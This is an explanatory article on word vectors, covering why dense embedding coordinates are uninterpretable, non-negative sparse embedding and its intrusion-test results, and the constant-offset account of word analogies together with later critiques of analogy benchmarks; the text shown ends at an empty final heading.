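# Sparse overcomplete word vectors and linear regularities in word embeddings

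## Word vectors and why their coordinates carry no meaning by themselves

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near each other. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Pear* and *plum* both occur near *ripe*, *juice* and *tree*, so they end up with similar vectors, and a program with no other information about fruit can treat them as related. In the 2010s, word vectors became standard input for document classifiers, parsers and question-answering systems.

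Each position in the list is a coordinate. Every coordinate has an obvious meaning in the oldest kind of word vector, but hardly any do in the shorter vectors that largely replaced it, because of how researchers build them.

### From counts to vectors

The simplest word vector is a tally with one coordinate for each context word, recording how strongly the target word goes with that context. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, call such count vectors "explicit". They built theirs from about 1.5 billion words of the English Wikipedia. They used the two words on either side of the target as contexts and treated each of the four positions separately. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words, this gives each vector roughly 758,000 coordinates. Nearly all are zero for a typical word. The median word had 415 non-zero entries, although *and*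 had 474,234.

Raw counts make poor entries, because *the* occurs near everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

In an invented corpus of one million word–context pairs, *pear* accounts for 1,000 pairs, the context *ripe* for 2,000 and the context *government* for 5,000. By chance, *pear* and *ripe* would occur together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 20 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 3.0. *Pear* and *government* would occur together 5 times by chance; if they do so once, the PMI is −1.6. If a pair never occurs, its PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Positive PMI (PPMI) sets all negative values, including minus infinity, to zero.

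PMI is known to overrate rare events. A misprint that occurs ten times in this corpus, once beside *pear*, scores 4.6, higher than *ripe*. Partly for this reason, *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) discarded infrequent pairs before computing PPMI.

Two operations compare vectors. The dot product multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

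cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Each coordinate of a count vector is easy to interpret because it corresponds to one context word. But the vector is long, and it has separate coordinates for related contexts such as *fruit* and *fruits*. Singular value decomposition (SVD) shortens it by factoring the table X of all count vectors, one row per word, into three matrices, X = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the space of contexts, all at right angles to each other. S holds one non-negative number per direction, its singular value, in descending order, and U gives each word's position along those directions. Keeping only the first few hundred columns of U gives each word a short vector. Together with the matching parts of S and V, these columns rebuild the closest approximation to X, in squared error,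 that a table of that rank can give. Contexts that occur with similar words, such as synonyms and inflected forms, merge into shared directions. But the short vectors are dense, meaning that nearly every entry is non-zero, and each coordinate mixes thousands of contexts.

Neural methods learn dense vectors without first building the full table. The best known is word2vec, a program from Google. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced its skip-gram model with negative sampling in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. The model gives every word two vectors, w for its role as target and c for its role as context. It is trained on real word–context pairs from the text and on pairs whose context is drawn at random. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training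 adjusts both vectors to improve the estimates. GloVe, from Stanford, instead uses the co-occurrence counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fit the vectors so that w · c, plus one constant for the word and one for the context, is close to the logarithm of the number of times the two words co-occur.

### The rotation argument

In both neural methods, the training objective depends on the vectors only through dot products between words and contexts, so individual coordinates are arbitrary. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose training has produced the vectors in the middle column below, and we rotate all of them by about 53 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

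| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *pear* (word) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| *plum* (word) | (2, 3) | (−1.2, 3.4) |
| *court* (word) | (0, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| *ripe* (context) | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |

Before the rotation, *pear* · *ripe* is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Afterwards it is −0.4 + 4.4 = 4. The products of *ripe* with *plum* and *court* also stay at 7 and −2, so every prediction is the same and both versions get the same training score. The cosines between words don't change either, remaining 0.99 for *pear* and *plum* and −0.89 for *pear* and *court*. But someone who interprets the first coordinate by listing its highest words would get *plum, pear, court* before the rotation and *court, pear, plum* after it.

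*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) pointed out that any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, can be applied to the word vectors without changing the products, provided the context vectors undergo the compensating change. If we double the first coordinate of every word above and halve it for *ripe*, the three products are still 4, 7 and −2, but this time the cosine between *pear* and *court* moves from −0.89 to −0.71. With d coordinates, the permitted changes form a family of d² dimensions, and d(d + 1)/2 − 1 of them alter cosines. At 300 coordinates those figures are 90,000 and 45,149. Carrington and colleagues concluded that one embedding may beat another on the benchmarks of the time, which mostly rely on cosines, partly because of which equally good solution its training happened to reach.

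Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, proved that the skip-gram objective does not determine a unique set of vectors, and noted that penalizing vector length, a remedy from 2019, still allows any rotation of the vectors. This ambiguity makes it hard to compute meaningful error bars, because a set of vectors and the same set with every sign flipped are equally probable, so the average over all solutions is zero. Their fix is to hold as many context vectors constant as there are coordinates. In practice they froze those vectors at values from an earlier fit, which makes the solution unique but does not make any coordinate interpretable. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) also advises against interpreting specific coordinate values, for embeddings in prediction models generally.

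In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained fastText, a relative of word2vec, twice on the Russian Wikipedia. If two runs of the same model give nearly the same cosines between words, their vectors can differ only by something close to a rotation. Zobnin compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each coordinate and found that the two runs' original coordinates had much less in common than the leading coordinates obtained by rotating both models to their SVD axes.

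### Where the argument stops

SVD is a partial exception because it requires orthogonal directions ordered by singular value. Carrington and colleagues showed that constraints like these, together with a rule for signs, leave exactly one solution. The solution is no longer unique if two singular values are equal, and if they are close, small changes in the data can change the directions substantially. Zobnin found that the later axes of the fastText models had singular values too similar for the axes to be determined reliably.

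A unique axis isn't necessarily meaningful, though. In one of the SVD models that Murphy and colleagues built, the nearest neighbours of *pear* by cosine are all fruits: *mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry* and *melon*. But the coordinate on which *pear* has its largest weight has the top words *action, records, government, record* and *search*, and the words at its negative end are *sound, need, s, species* and *award*. Another coordinate, picked at random from a 300-coordinate SVD model, has the top words *well, long, if, year* and *watch*. SVD finds the directions that account for most of the variation across the whole vocabulary, and that criterion doesn't favour directions that group fruits.

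The other exception is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments. If the starting vectors are rotated, plain gradient descent produces the same training run, rotated. Adam and Adagrad do not, because they scale the step separately for each coordinate, as *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) explains. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) traced the difference to squaring gradients entry by entry, since the result depends on whether the squaring comes before or after the rotation. Singh tested this on transformers, the networks behind current language models, whose attention weights also matter only through a product of two matrices. Two copies that differed only by a rotation stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent. Under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their products were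 56% apart.

Singh's result is relevant to word vectors because GloVe is trained with Adagrad. Rotating the vectors leaves the objective unchanged but may affect training. However, Singh measured which solution an optimiser reaches, not whether people can interpret its coordinates, and even Adam behaves the same when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. The result therefore barely weakens the case for treating a dense coordinate as meaningless until someone shows otherwise.

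### Two remedies, and the vocabulary of sparse coding

Some researchers responded by changing the coordinates, rewriting each vector so that every position would group words people recognise as related. Others kept the coordinates and looked for meaningful directions, which could lie at any angle to the axes. A relation such as singular to plural might correspond to a roughly constant difference between vectors. Rotating the space rotates all these differences together, so they stay roughly constant whichever axes are used.

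A vector is sparse if most of its coordinates are exactly zero. A new description of a vector is overcomplete if it has more coordinates than the original. A dictionary is a learned set of directions, called atoms. Sparse coding approximates each vector x as a weighted sum of a few atoms, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_K d_K. The weights a₁ to a_K are the vector's new coordinates.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). That makes three atoms for a two-dimensional space, so the dictionary is overcomplete. The vector (3, 4) is 3 of the first atom plus 4 of the second, or simply 5 of the third. To choose between such mixtures, sparse coding minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a charge on the weights, commonly the sum of their absolute values:

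‖x − Σ a_k d_k‖² + λ Σ |a_k|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for the mixture of two atoms and 5 for the single atom, so the single atom is preferred. The penalty also removes the freedom to rotate. A rotation can turn the weight vector (5, 0), which lies along an axis, into (3, 4) without changing its length, but this raises the penalty from 5 to 7.

The idea came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) treated small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. They minimised reconstruction error plus a penalty that rises when activity spreads over many weights. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings. Most of the patterns became small, localised edges at particular angles and scales,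 much like the patterns to which simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond. Principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, had produced patterns spread over the whole patch, and the vast majority resembled no known cells. The 1996 code had 192 patterns for 256 pixels, so by a plain count it was not overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, took up the overcomplete case, where the patterns outnumber the effective dimensions of the input and therefore overlap. The sparsity penalty then keeps active only the patterns needed to represent a given image.

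### Asking people whether a coordinate makes sense

Sparsity determines which axes to use. Whether those axes mean anything to a reader has to be tested, usually with the word-intrusion test. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced this test for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes and represent each theme as a ranking of words by probability.

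The experimenter takes the five most probable words in a theme and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this theme but probable in another, so that it does not stand out merely by being rare. A participant sees the six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Most people choose *apple* at once from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but they can only guess when the words are *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*. The score for a theme is the share of participants who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues gave each set to eight paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that the type of model that usually predicted unseen text best had the least coherent themes. A model can predict well even if its parts are hard for people to interpret, as is the case with the SVD space around *pear*.

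The test carries over to word vectors with a coordinate in place of the theme. Murphy and colleagues kept six words, so a participant who guesses is right 16.7% of the time. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, showed four top words and an intruder, which raises the guessing rate to 20%. The rate also depends on how answers are counted. Murphy and colleagues took the majority vote of three workers. If all three guessed blindly, at least two would pick the true intruder only 7.4% of the time, though the rate returns to 16.7% if a random draw settles every three-way split.

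## Non-negative sparse embedding (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012)

Murphy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University converted SVD word vectors into a form in which people could interpret most of the coordinates. Their method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), is sparse coding with the added constraint that no weight may be negative. They justified both sparsity and non-negativity by citing how people describe concepts.

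### From property lists to constraints

When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concrete concept, the pooled answers typically include about 10 to 20, and lists for different kinds of thing overlap little. For example, animals have limbs, vehicles have wheels, and few things besides insects have antennae. Memorising negative facts, such as that dogs have no wheels, would also be wasteful.

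Murphy and colleagues drew three requirements from this. Each word should have only a few active features, so the method penalises weights. The features should record only positive facts, so weights cannot fall below zero. A full adult vocabulary needs many kinds of feature, so the vector should have many coordinates. PPMI count vectors meet all three requirements but keep *fruit* and *fruits* separate, while SVD merges them but makes the vectors dense. NNSE was an attempt to merge such forms while keeping the vectors sparse.

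The argument about negative facts is only an analogy. The sign of an SVD coordinate is arbitrary, so a negative value does not necessarily represent something the word lacks.

In 2008, Mitchell and others predicted brain activity from how strongly a noun is associated with each of 25 hand-picked verbs. These features were easy to interpret. *Motorbike*, for example, scored 0.87 on *ride* and 0.00 on *taste*. But Murphy and colleagues pointed out in their talk on NNSE that 25 verbs cannot represent arbitrary concepts. They wanted features that were just as easy to interpret and that software could learn from text.

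### The objective

NNSE looks for the atoms and weights that minimise

Σ_i ( ‖x_i − Σ_k a_ik d_k‖² + λ Σ_k |a_ik| ), with every a_ik ≥ 0 and every ‖d_k‖ ≤ 1

Here x_i is the input vector of word i, d_k is atom k, and a_ik is the weight of atom k in word i. A word's weights together form its new vector.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which can make weights exactly zero. For example, if there is only one atom, with length 1 and dot product p with x, the best weight is p − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Murphy and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so in this example the weight is zero when p is below 0.025.

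The limit on the atoms' length is needed because halving every weight and doubling every atom would otherwise halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Because weights cannot be negative, atoms can only be added, not subtracted. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector to reconstruct is (0, 1). If weights can have either sign, 1.25 times the second atom minus 0.75 times the first gives the vector exactly. If weights must be non-negative, the best reconstruction is 0.8 times the second atom, which has an error of 0.6. Only a new or different atom can remove this error. Non-negativity therefore rules out describing a word as one theme minus another, but it requires more atoms.

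The atoms may contain negative numbers, unlike those in the older non-negative sparse coding method. The SVD input has negative entries, which non-negative weights on non-negative atoms cannot reproduce.

Finding the best atoms and weights together is hard, but finding either is easy when the other is fixed. The software alternates between them until the result stops changing, though it may not find the best solution.

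### The input

Murphy and colleagues took their text from ClueWeb, a large collection of English web pages. They parsed 16 billion words to extract grammatical relations, which for *coach* might include being modified by *successful* or being the object of *fires*. They also counted the occurrences of each word in each of 10 million documents. They converted both sets of counts to PPMI, reduced each to 1,000 coordinates by SVD and joined the results into a table of 35,560 words by 2,000 coordinates.

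Starting from SVD vectors instead of raw counts saved a great deal of computation. It also limited NNSE to the information that SVD had kept, so the comparison between the two is largely of how they represent that information.

The NNSE vectors in the study were sparse but not overcomplete, since the longest had 1,000 coordinates, half as many as the input. Murphy and colleagues noted that the method can produce vectors with more coordinates than the input, and Faruqui and colleagues later built such vectors.

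### The same accuracy from more coordinates

Five tests compared the vectors with human judgements. Two involved sorting nouns into categories, two compared cosines with people's similarity ratings, and one used 80 synonym questions from an examination for learners of English. SVD did best with 200 to 300 coordinates. NNSE did much worse with few coordinates but kept improving as the number grew, and reached a similar peak at about 1,000.

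The brain-imaging test used functional MRI scans of nine people thinking about the properties of 60 everyday things. For each person, Murphy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts brain activity from a word's vector. They trained it on 58 words, predicted the scans for the other two, and checked whether the predictions matched the right scans. Guessing would succeed half the time. The best SVD and NNSE models were almost equally accurate, but Murphy and colleagues warned that noise in the scans may limit the accuracy of any model. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of vector are equally good.

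Overall, NNSE matched SVD's accuracy but needed three to five times as many coordinates to do so. Its advantage had to come from interpretability.

### How sparse, and how coherent

The table combines the study's sparsity figures for NNSE with the share of intruders that people found in the word-intrusion test.

| Coordinates | Active coordinates per NNSE word | Words per NNSE coordinate | Zeros in NNSE, as printed | Intruders found, NNSE | Intruders found, SVD |
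|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 6,422.4 | 81.94% | 72% | 44% |
| 300 | 28.8 | 3,418.5 | 90.39% | 92.33% | 46.33% |
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 1,818.2 | 99.95% | 85.67% | 27.67% |

The figure of 99.95% zeros must be a mistake, because if 51.1 of 1,000 coordinates are active, about 94.9% are zero. The number of words per coordinate gives the same percentage. The other two rows are consistent. Murphy and colleagues suggested that shorter NNSE vectors have a smaller share of zeros because each coordinate has to cover several concepts.

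Vectors with 95% zeros are still sparse, but 51 active coordinates is many more than the 10 to 20 properties that people list. The average coordinate is also active for about 1,800 words, and the intrusion test uses only the top five, so a coordinate can pass even if the rest have little in common.

At 300 coordinates, people found the intruder in 92.33% of the NNSE sets and 46.33% of the SVD sets, the best score for each method. NNSE needed more than 300 coordinates to reach its best accuracy on the other tests. With each method at the size where it was most accurate on those tests, people found the intruder in 85.67% of the NNSE sets and 46.33% of the SVD sets.

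The scores may partly reflect grammar. The paper's sample set is *bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet*. The intruder, *quickly*, is the only adverb among nouns, so people can pick it out without noticing that the other words are parts of a house. The procedure did not require intruders to match the other words' part of speech, and the paper does not report how many sets have this flaw. One of five randomly chosen NNSE coordinates has the top words *nosy, averse, leery, unsympathetic* and *snotty*. These are all adjectives but only loosely related in meaning, so almost any noun would stand out. Another has *delhi, india, bombay, chennai* and *madras*, whose shared meaning is obvious. SVD scored far lower with intruders chosen the same way, so NNSE coordinates are clearly more coherent, but the 92.33% does not measure coherence of meaning alone.

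The study also compared only the full method with SVD, so it could not separate the effect of sparsity from that of non-negativity. *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence from skip-gram vectors trained with a non-negativity rule but no sparsity penalty, an approach chosen to avoid holding NNSE's whole input table in memory. People found 94.80% of the intruders, compared with 32.62% for ordinary skip-gram. That score came from a version that set negative values to zero during training and took smaller steps whenever too many coordinates were about to turn negative. Setting negative values to zero without adjusting the steps reached only 61.40%. Non-negativity can apparently make coordinates much more coherent without a separate sparsity penalty, but it also creates zeros, so this experiment does not fully separate the two effects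 either.

### What the coordinates of *motorbike* contain

These are the five strongest coordinates of *motorbike* in NNSE, with some of their top words and the themes that Murphy and colleagues saw in them.

| Weight | Some of the top words | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | *bike, mtb, harley, bicycle, giro* | cycling and motorcycling |
| 0.35 | *canoe, scooter, kayak, lawnmower, wheelchair* | leisure vehicles |
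| 0.15 | *sedan, dealership, convertible, minivan* | vehicle sales |
| 0.10 | *attorney, malpractice, litigation, injury* | accidents and lawsuits |
| 0.08 | *speedway, indy, racing, nascar* | racing |

Only the first two coordinates describe what kind of thing a motorbike is, while the other three reflect what people write about on web pages that mention vehicles. None of the five is the sort of property people list, such as having two wheels or an engine. The groups are also loose. The strongest coordinate mixes mountain bikes (*mtb*) and the Giro, a cycle race, with Harley-Davidsons, and the group named "leisure vehicles" includes wheelchairs.

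The cognitive argument was about properties, but many of the coordinates represent topics. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that NNSE could not reproduce the property-listing exercise. They contrasted it with Strudel, a 2010 model that extracts properties explicitly. Strudel gives *ride*, *sidecar* and *helmet* for *motorbike*, for example, but does not merge different names for the same property.

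The results are better for words with several meanings. In their talk, Murphy and colleagues showed the five strongest coordinates of *apple*. Two contain fruit, and the other three contain audio and video software, computer processors, and phone makers. They concluded that each coordinate corresponds to only one sense of the word. This fits *apple*, but *motorbike* has one ordinary meaning and its coordinates still cover five themes, so separate coordinates do not necessarily indicate separate senses.

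NNSE gives *pear* two fruit coordinates, one for singular nouns and one for plurals. The strongest, with a weight of 0.84, has *raspberry*, *peach* and *mango* among its top words, and the next, at 0.25, has *peaches*, *apricots* and *plums*. These coordinates are far easier to interpret than the SVD coordinate that grouped *pear* with *action* and *records*, but merging contexts was supposed to reduce distinctions such as singular versus plural.

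### Adding brain data and phrases

*Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning* (Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues, 2014) added brain recordings to the training data. For 60 nouns, each word's weights had to reconstruct both its text vector and one person's brain activity, using a separate dictionary for each. The researchers then used the vectors to tell which of two words other people were viewing in a scanner. The joint vectors did 6% better on average than the best text-only NNSE vectors.

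The study also raised doubts about the 2012 settings. With λ at 0.05, four of the 60 nouns had no active coordinates, so Fyshe and colleagues halved λ. Text-only accuracy on the brain task fell as they added coordinates, whereas in 2012 it had risen. They suggested that this might be because they used only nouns. In their joint model with 1,000 coordinates, every coordinate was active for more than about a quarter of the words, so the average word had over 250 active coordinates. That is much further from a short list of properties than the average of 51 in 2012.

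Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015), in *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, extended NNSE to phrases such as *military aid* by penalizing any difference between a phrase's vector and the average of its two words' vectors. To test this, they combined the vectors of an adjective and a noun and ranked about 4,600 phrases by how well they matched the combined vector. The correct phrase came first 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a weighted sum of SVD vectors. They also repeated the intrusion test on ordinary NNSE with 1,000 coordinates and got 86.2%, close to the 2012 result.

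Mixed senses remained a problem for phrases. People judged *large number* and *great majority* to be very similar, but the strongest coordinate of *great majority* was about elections, and its top words were *candidacy, candidate* and *caucus*. Averaging the vectors for *great* and *majority* had carried over the political sense of *majority*.

### The same constraints on other data

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used the same sparsity and non-negativity constraints to learn vectors from people's judgements about images of 1,854 kinds of object, rather than from text. The coordinates were reproducible and captured an object's category, use and appearance. These are much closer to the properties in the original cognitive argument than the lawsuits and dealerships that NNSE associated with *motorbike*. The difference suggests that NNSE's topics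 came more from the web text than from the constraints.

The approach is still in use. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)* (2025) applies it to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one vector space. The method splits each vector into one part per concept and builds each part from a group of atoms with non-negative weights, so that a user can search for images by a single concept in a busy scene. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) argued that existing methods give only limited access to the dimensions behind similarity data, and introduced a general method for finding interpretable dimensions in such data from psychology, neuroscience and AI.

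## Constant offsets between related words (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013)

NNSE gave word vectors new coordinates that people could interpret. The other approach leaves the dense vectors unchanged and uses the differences between them. Psychologists had already used such differences in 1973 to explain how people solve analogies.

### The parallelogram model

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in a space. In their model, "a is to b as c is to d" means that the step from a to b has the same length and direction as the step from c to d, so that the four points form a parallelogram. The ideal answer to "a is to b as c is to what?" lies at c + b − a. If no concept lies exactly there, people should prefer the available answer closest to that point. For example, if the step from *son* to *daughter* changes only the sex, the same step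 from *uncle* leads to *aunt*.

To test this, Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a space that Nancy Henley had built in 1969. She had asked people to rate how different each pair of 30 mammals was, and had placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances matched the ratings. The dimensions corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students 30 questions such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", with four animals to choose from. The students' first choice was the animal closest to the ideal point (*cow*, in this example) 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

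The model also predicts that two questions with the same ideal point will get the same answers, whatever animals they mention. This was only approximately true, as the answers differed more than chance would explain, mostly because of a few questions. In a third experiment, students learned about invented animals purely from analogies. One of these animals, the "bof", was meant to lie between the elephant and the camel. When the students later rated how different a bof was from each real animal, their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances from the bof's intended position.

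The space in these experiments came from human judgements about a single kind of thing. The results did not establish whether equal steps exist across a whole vocabulary, or whether software could find them from text alone.

### The method of 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported such steps in vectors from a recurrent neural network. The network reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word from the current one and a running summary of what came before. The weights that feed a word into the network serve as its vector. Nothing in the training tells the network about grammar or about pairs of words. Even so, *apple* minus *apples*, *car* minus *cars* and *family* minus *families* came out roughly equal. Mikolov and colleagues proposed that each relation has its own constant offset, and they used this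 to answer analogy questions in three steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute y = b − a + c.
3. Return the word whose vector has the highest cosine with y.

The table works through "*year* is to *years* as *law* is to what?" with invented vectors.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with y |
|---|---|---|
| *year* | (1, 0, 0) | −0.17 |
| *years* | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.17 |
| *law* | (0, 1, 0) | 0.85 |
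| *laws* | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 |
| *court* | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.10 |

The offset from *year* to *years* is (−0.2, 0, 0.6). Adding this offset to *law* gives y = (−0.2, 1, 0.6). No word has that vector, but *laws* comes closest. The offset from *law* to *laws* is (0, −0.2, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.9 with the first offset.

### The first results

Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 grammatical questions, now known as the Microsoft set. They took 100 of the most frequent words in each of four classes (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and verbs) and matched each word with five others from its class. This gave 1,000 questions for each of eight relations, such as *good* to *better* or *see* to *saw*. The vocabulary has 82,000 words, so a random guess is almost never correct.

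They trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news and compared it with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that applies SVD to word counts, trained on the same text. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, 320 coordinates | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| LSA, 640 coordinates | 9.6 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
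| Recurrent, 80 coordinates | 9.3 | 5.2 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Recurrent, 320 coordinates | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent, 640 coordinates | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Recurrent, 1,600 coordinates | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

The best recurrent score, 39.6%, came from a composite of several systems with five times as many coordinates as the best LSA model. With 320 coordinates each, the recurrent model scored 28.5% and LSA scored 16.5%, though their scores on nouns were almost the same. More coordinates would probably not have helped LSA, because its score fell when the number increased from 320 to 640.

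Not all other neural vectors showed the pattern. On 6,632 questions whose words appeared in every vocabulary, the 80-coordinate recurrent vectors scored 19.0%. Another neural model scored 18.7% with 100 coordinates, and a third scored 5.0%. Both of these other models were trained on only 37 million words.

For relations of meaning, Mikolov and colleagues used a benchmark from the SemEval-2012 competition, in which systems rank word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. Given the model pair *clothing* and *shirt*, the method scores the pair *dish* and *bowl* by the cosine between the vector *shirt* − *clothing* + *dish* and the vector for *bowl*. Its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This beat the best earlier system, which had reached 0.230, even though the vectors were not trained for the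 task, but a correlation of 0.275 is weak.

### The Google set

A second test set from 2013, by Mikolov and others at Google, became the standard one. It has 10,675 grammatical questions and 8,869 semantic ones, such as *Athens* to *Greece* or *boy* to *girl*. ACL's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives these early scores:

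| Vectors | Semantic | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 640 coordinates | 9.0% | 36.0% |
| word2vec, CBOW, 640 coordinates | 24.0% | 64.0% |
| word2vec, skip-gram, 640 coordinates | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| GloVe, 300 coordinates | 81.9% | 69.3% |

CBOW, word2vec's other training method, predicts a word from the words around it. The GloVe vectors were trained on 42 billion words of text, which partly explains their lead. The recurrent network scored only 9.0%, so the earliest vectors gave little support to the claim about meaning, as opposed to grammar.

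Questions about countries and their capitals account for 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions, so a model that handles capitals well can score highly on the semantic part while failing on the other relations.

### Excluding the question words

In the worked example, *laws* scored highest. With real vectors, the highest-scoring word is usually one of the words in the question. The search formula in the 2013 paper covers the whole vocabulary, but standard software, including word2vec's own, removes a, b and c from the candidates before picking an answer.

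Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the question words a, b and c as answers, which the usual rule excludes. On the Google set, with skip-gram vectors, the nearest word to y was c in 93% of cases and b in 5%, which leaves at most 2% for the right answer. The same vectors had scored about 60% under the usual rule. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the test with Google's published word2vec vectors and found a smaller drop, from 74% to 21%. The drop is large in both cases, though its size evidently depends on the vectors.

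Ruling out answers that a person would never give can make a failure look like a success. Suppose training had instead placed *laws* at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The offset from *law* to *laws* would be (0.6, −0.2, 0), which has a cosine of −0.3 with the offset from *year* to *years*. The closest word to y would be *law*, at 0.85, with *laws* well behind at 0.57. The software removes *law*, however, so it would still answer *laws*, because *court* and the other candidates are further from y. The test would count this as correct although the two offsets point in different directions.

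Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed algebraically why this happens. Let o be the offset b − a, and let o′ be the offset d − c, where d is the right answer. Then

y · d = c · d + o · o′ + o · c

The first term measures how similar c and d are. Only the second compares the offsets, and the third doesn't depend on the answer. In both versions of the example, c · d is 0.8. The second term is 0.36 in the first version and −0.12 in the other, but the test counts both as correct. When Fournier and colleagues computed the terms for Google's word2vec vectors across 40 relations, the second was always positive on average, but almost always smaller than the first.

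Researchers disagreed about the cause. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the offsets are usually too short to move y away from c. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so length can't be the reason. For vectors of length 1, y is closer to d than to c only if o · o′ is greater than 1 − cos(c, d). In the example, this threshold is 0.2, so an o · o′ of 0.36 is large enough but −0.12 is not. For real offsets, o · o′ is usually too small because the offsets aren't parallel enough.

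The exclusion rule also makes some reasonable questions impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues give the example "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?", where the rule excludes the correct answer, *white*.

### How far the neighbours alone get

If the answer is often the nearest neighbour of c, a method that ignores a and b should also do well. Linzen tested this on the Google set and found that the nearest neighbour of c was the right answer for 70% of the plural questions. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence that the singular–plural offset is constant.

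But plurals were an extreme case. Over the whole set, the offset method scored about 60%, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour of c and 31% for the word nearest to b + c, which leaves out only a. The offset method beat the simpler ones in every category, so the first pair of words contributes to its accuracy.

Linzen also reversed the questions. A constant offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy was 69% from city to state and only 17% from state to city. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a state has many cities. The drop from 90% to 53% for the capitals of well-known countries is harder to explain this way, since each of those countries has one capital.

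These baselines matter when researchers use analogy scores to choose between embeddings. Linzen's skip-gram vectors scored 58% when trained with contexts of ten words on either side, and 53% with two. But the two-word vectors offered better evidence of constant offsets, because they beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points, while the ten-word vectors beat it by 33.

### A balanced test

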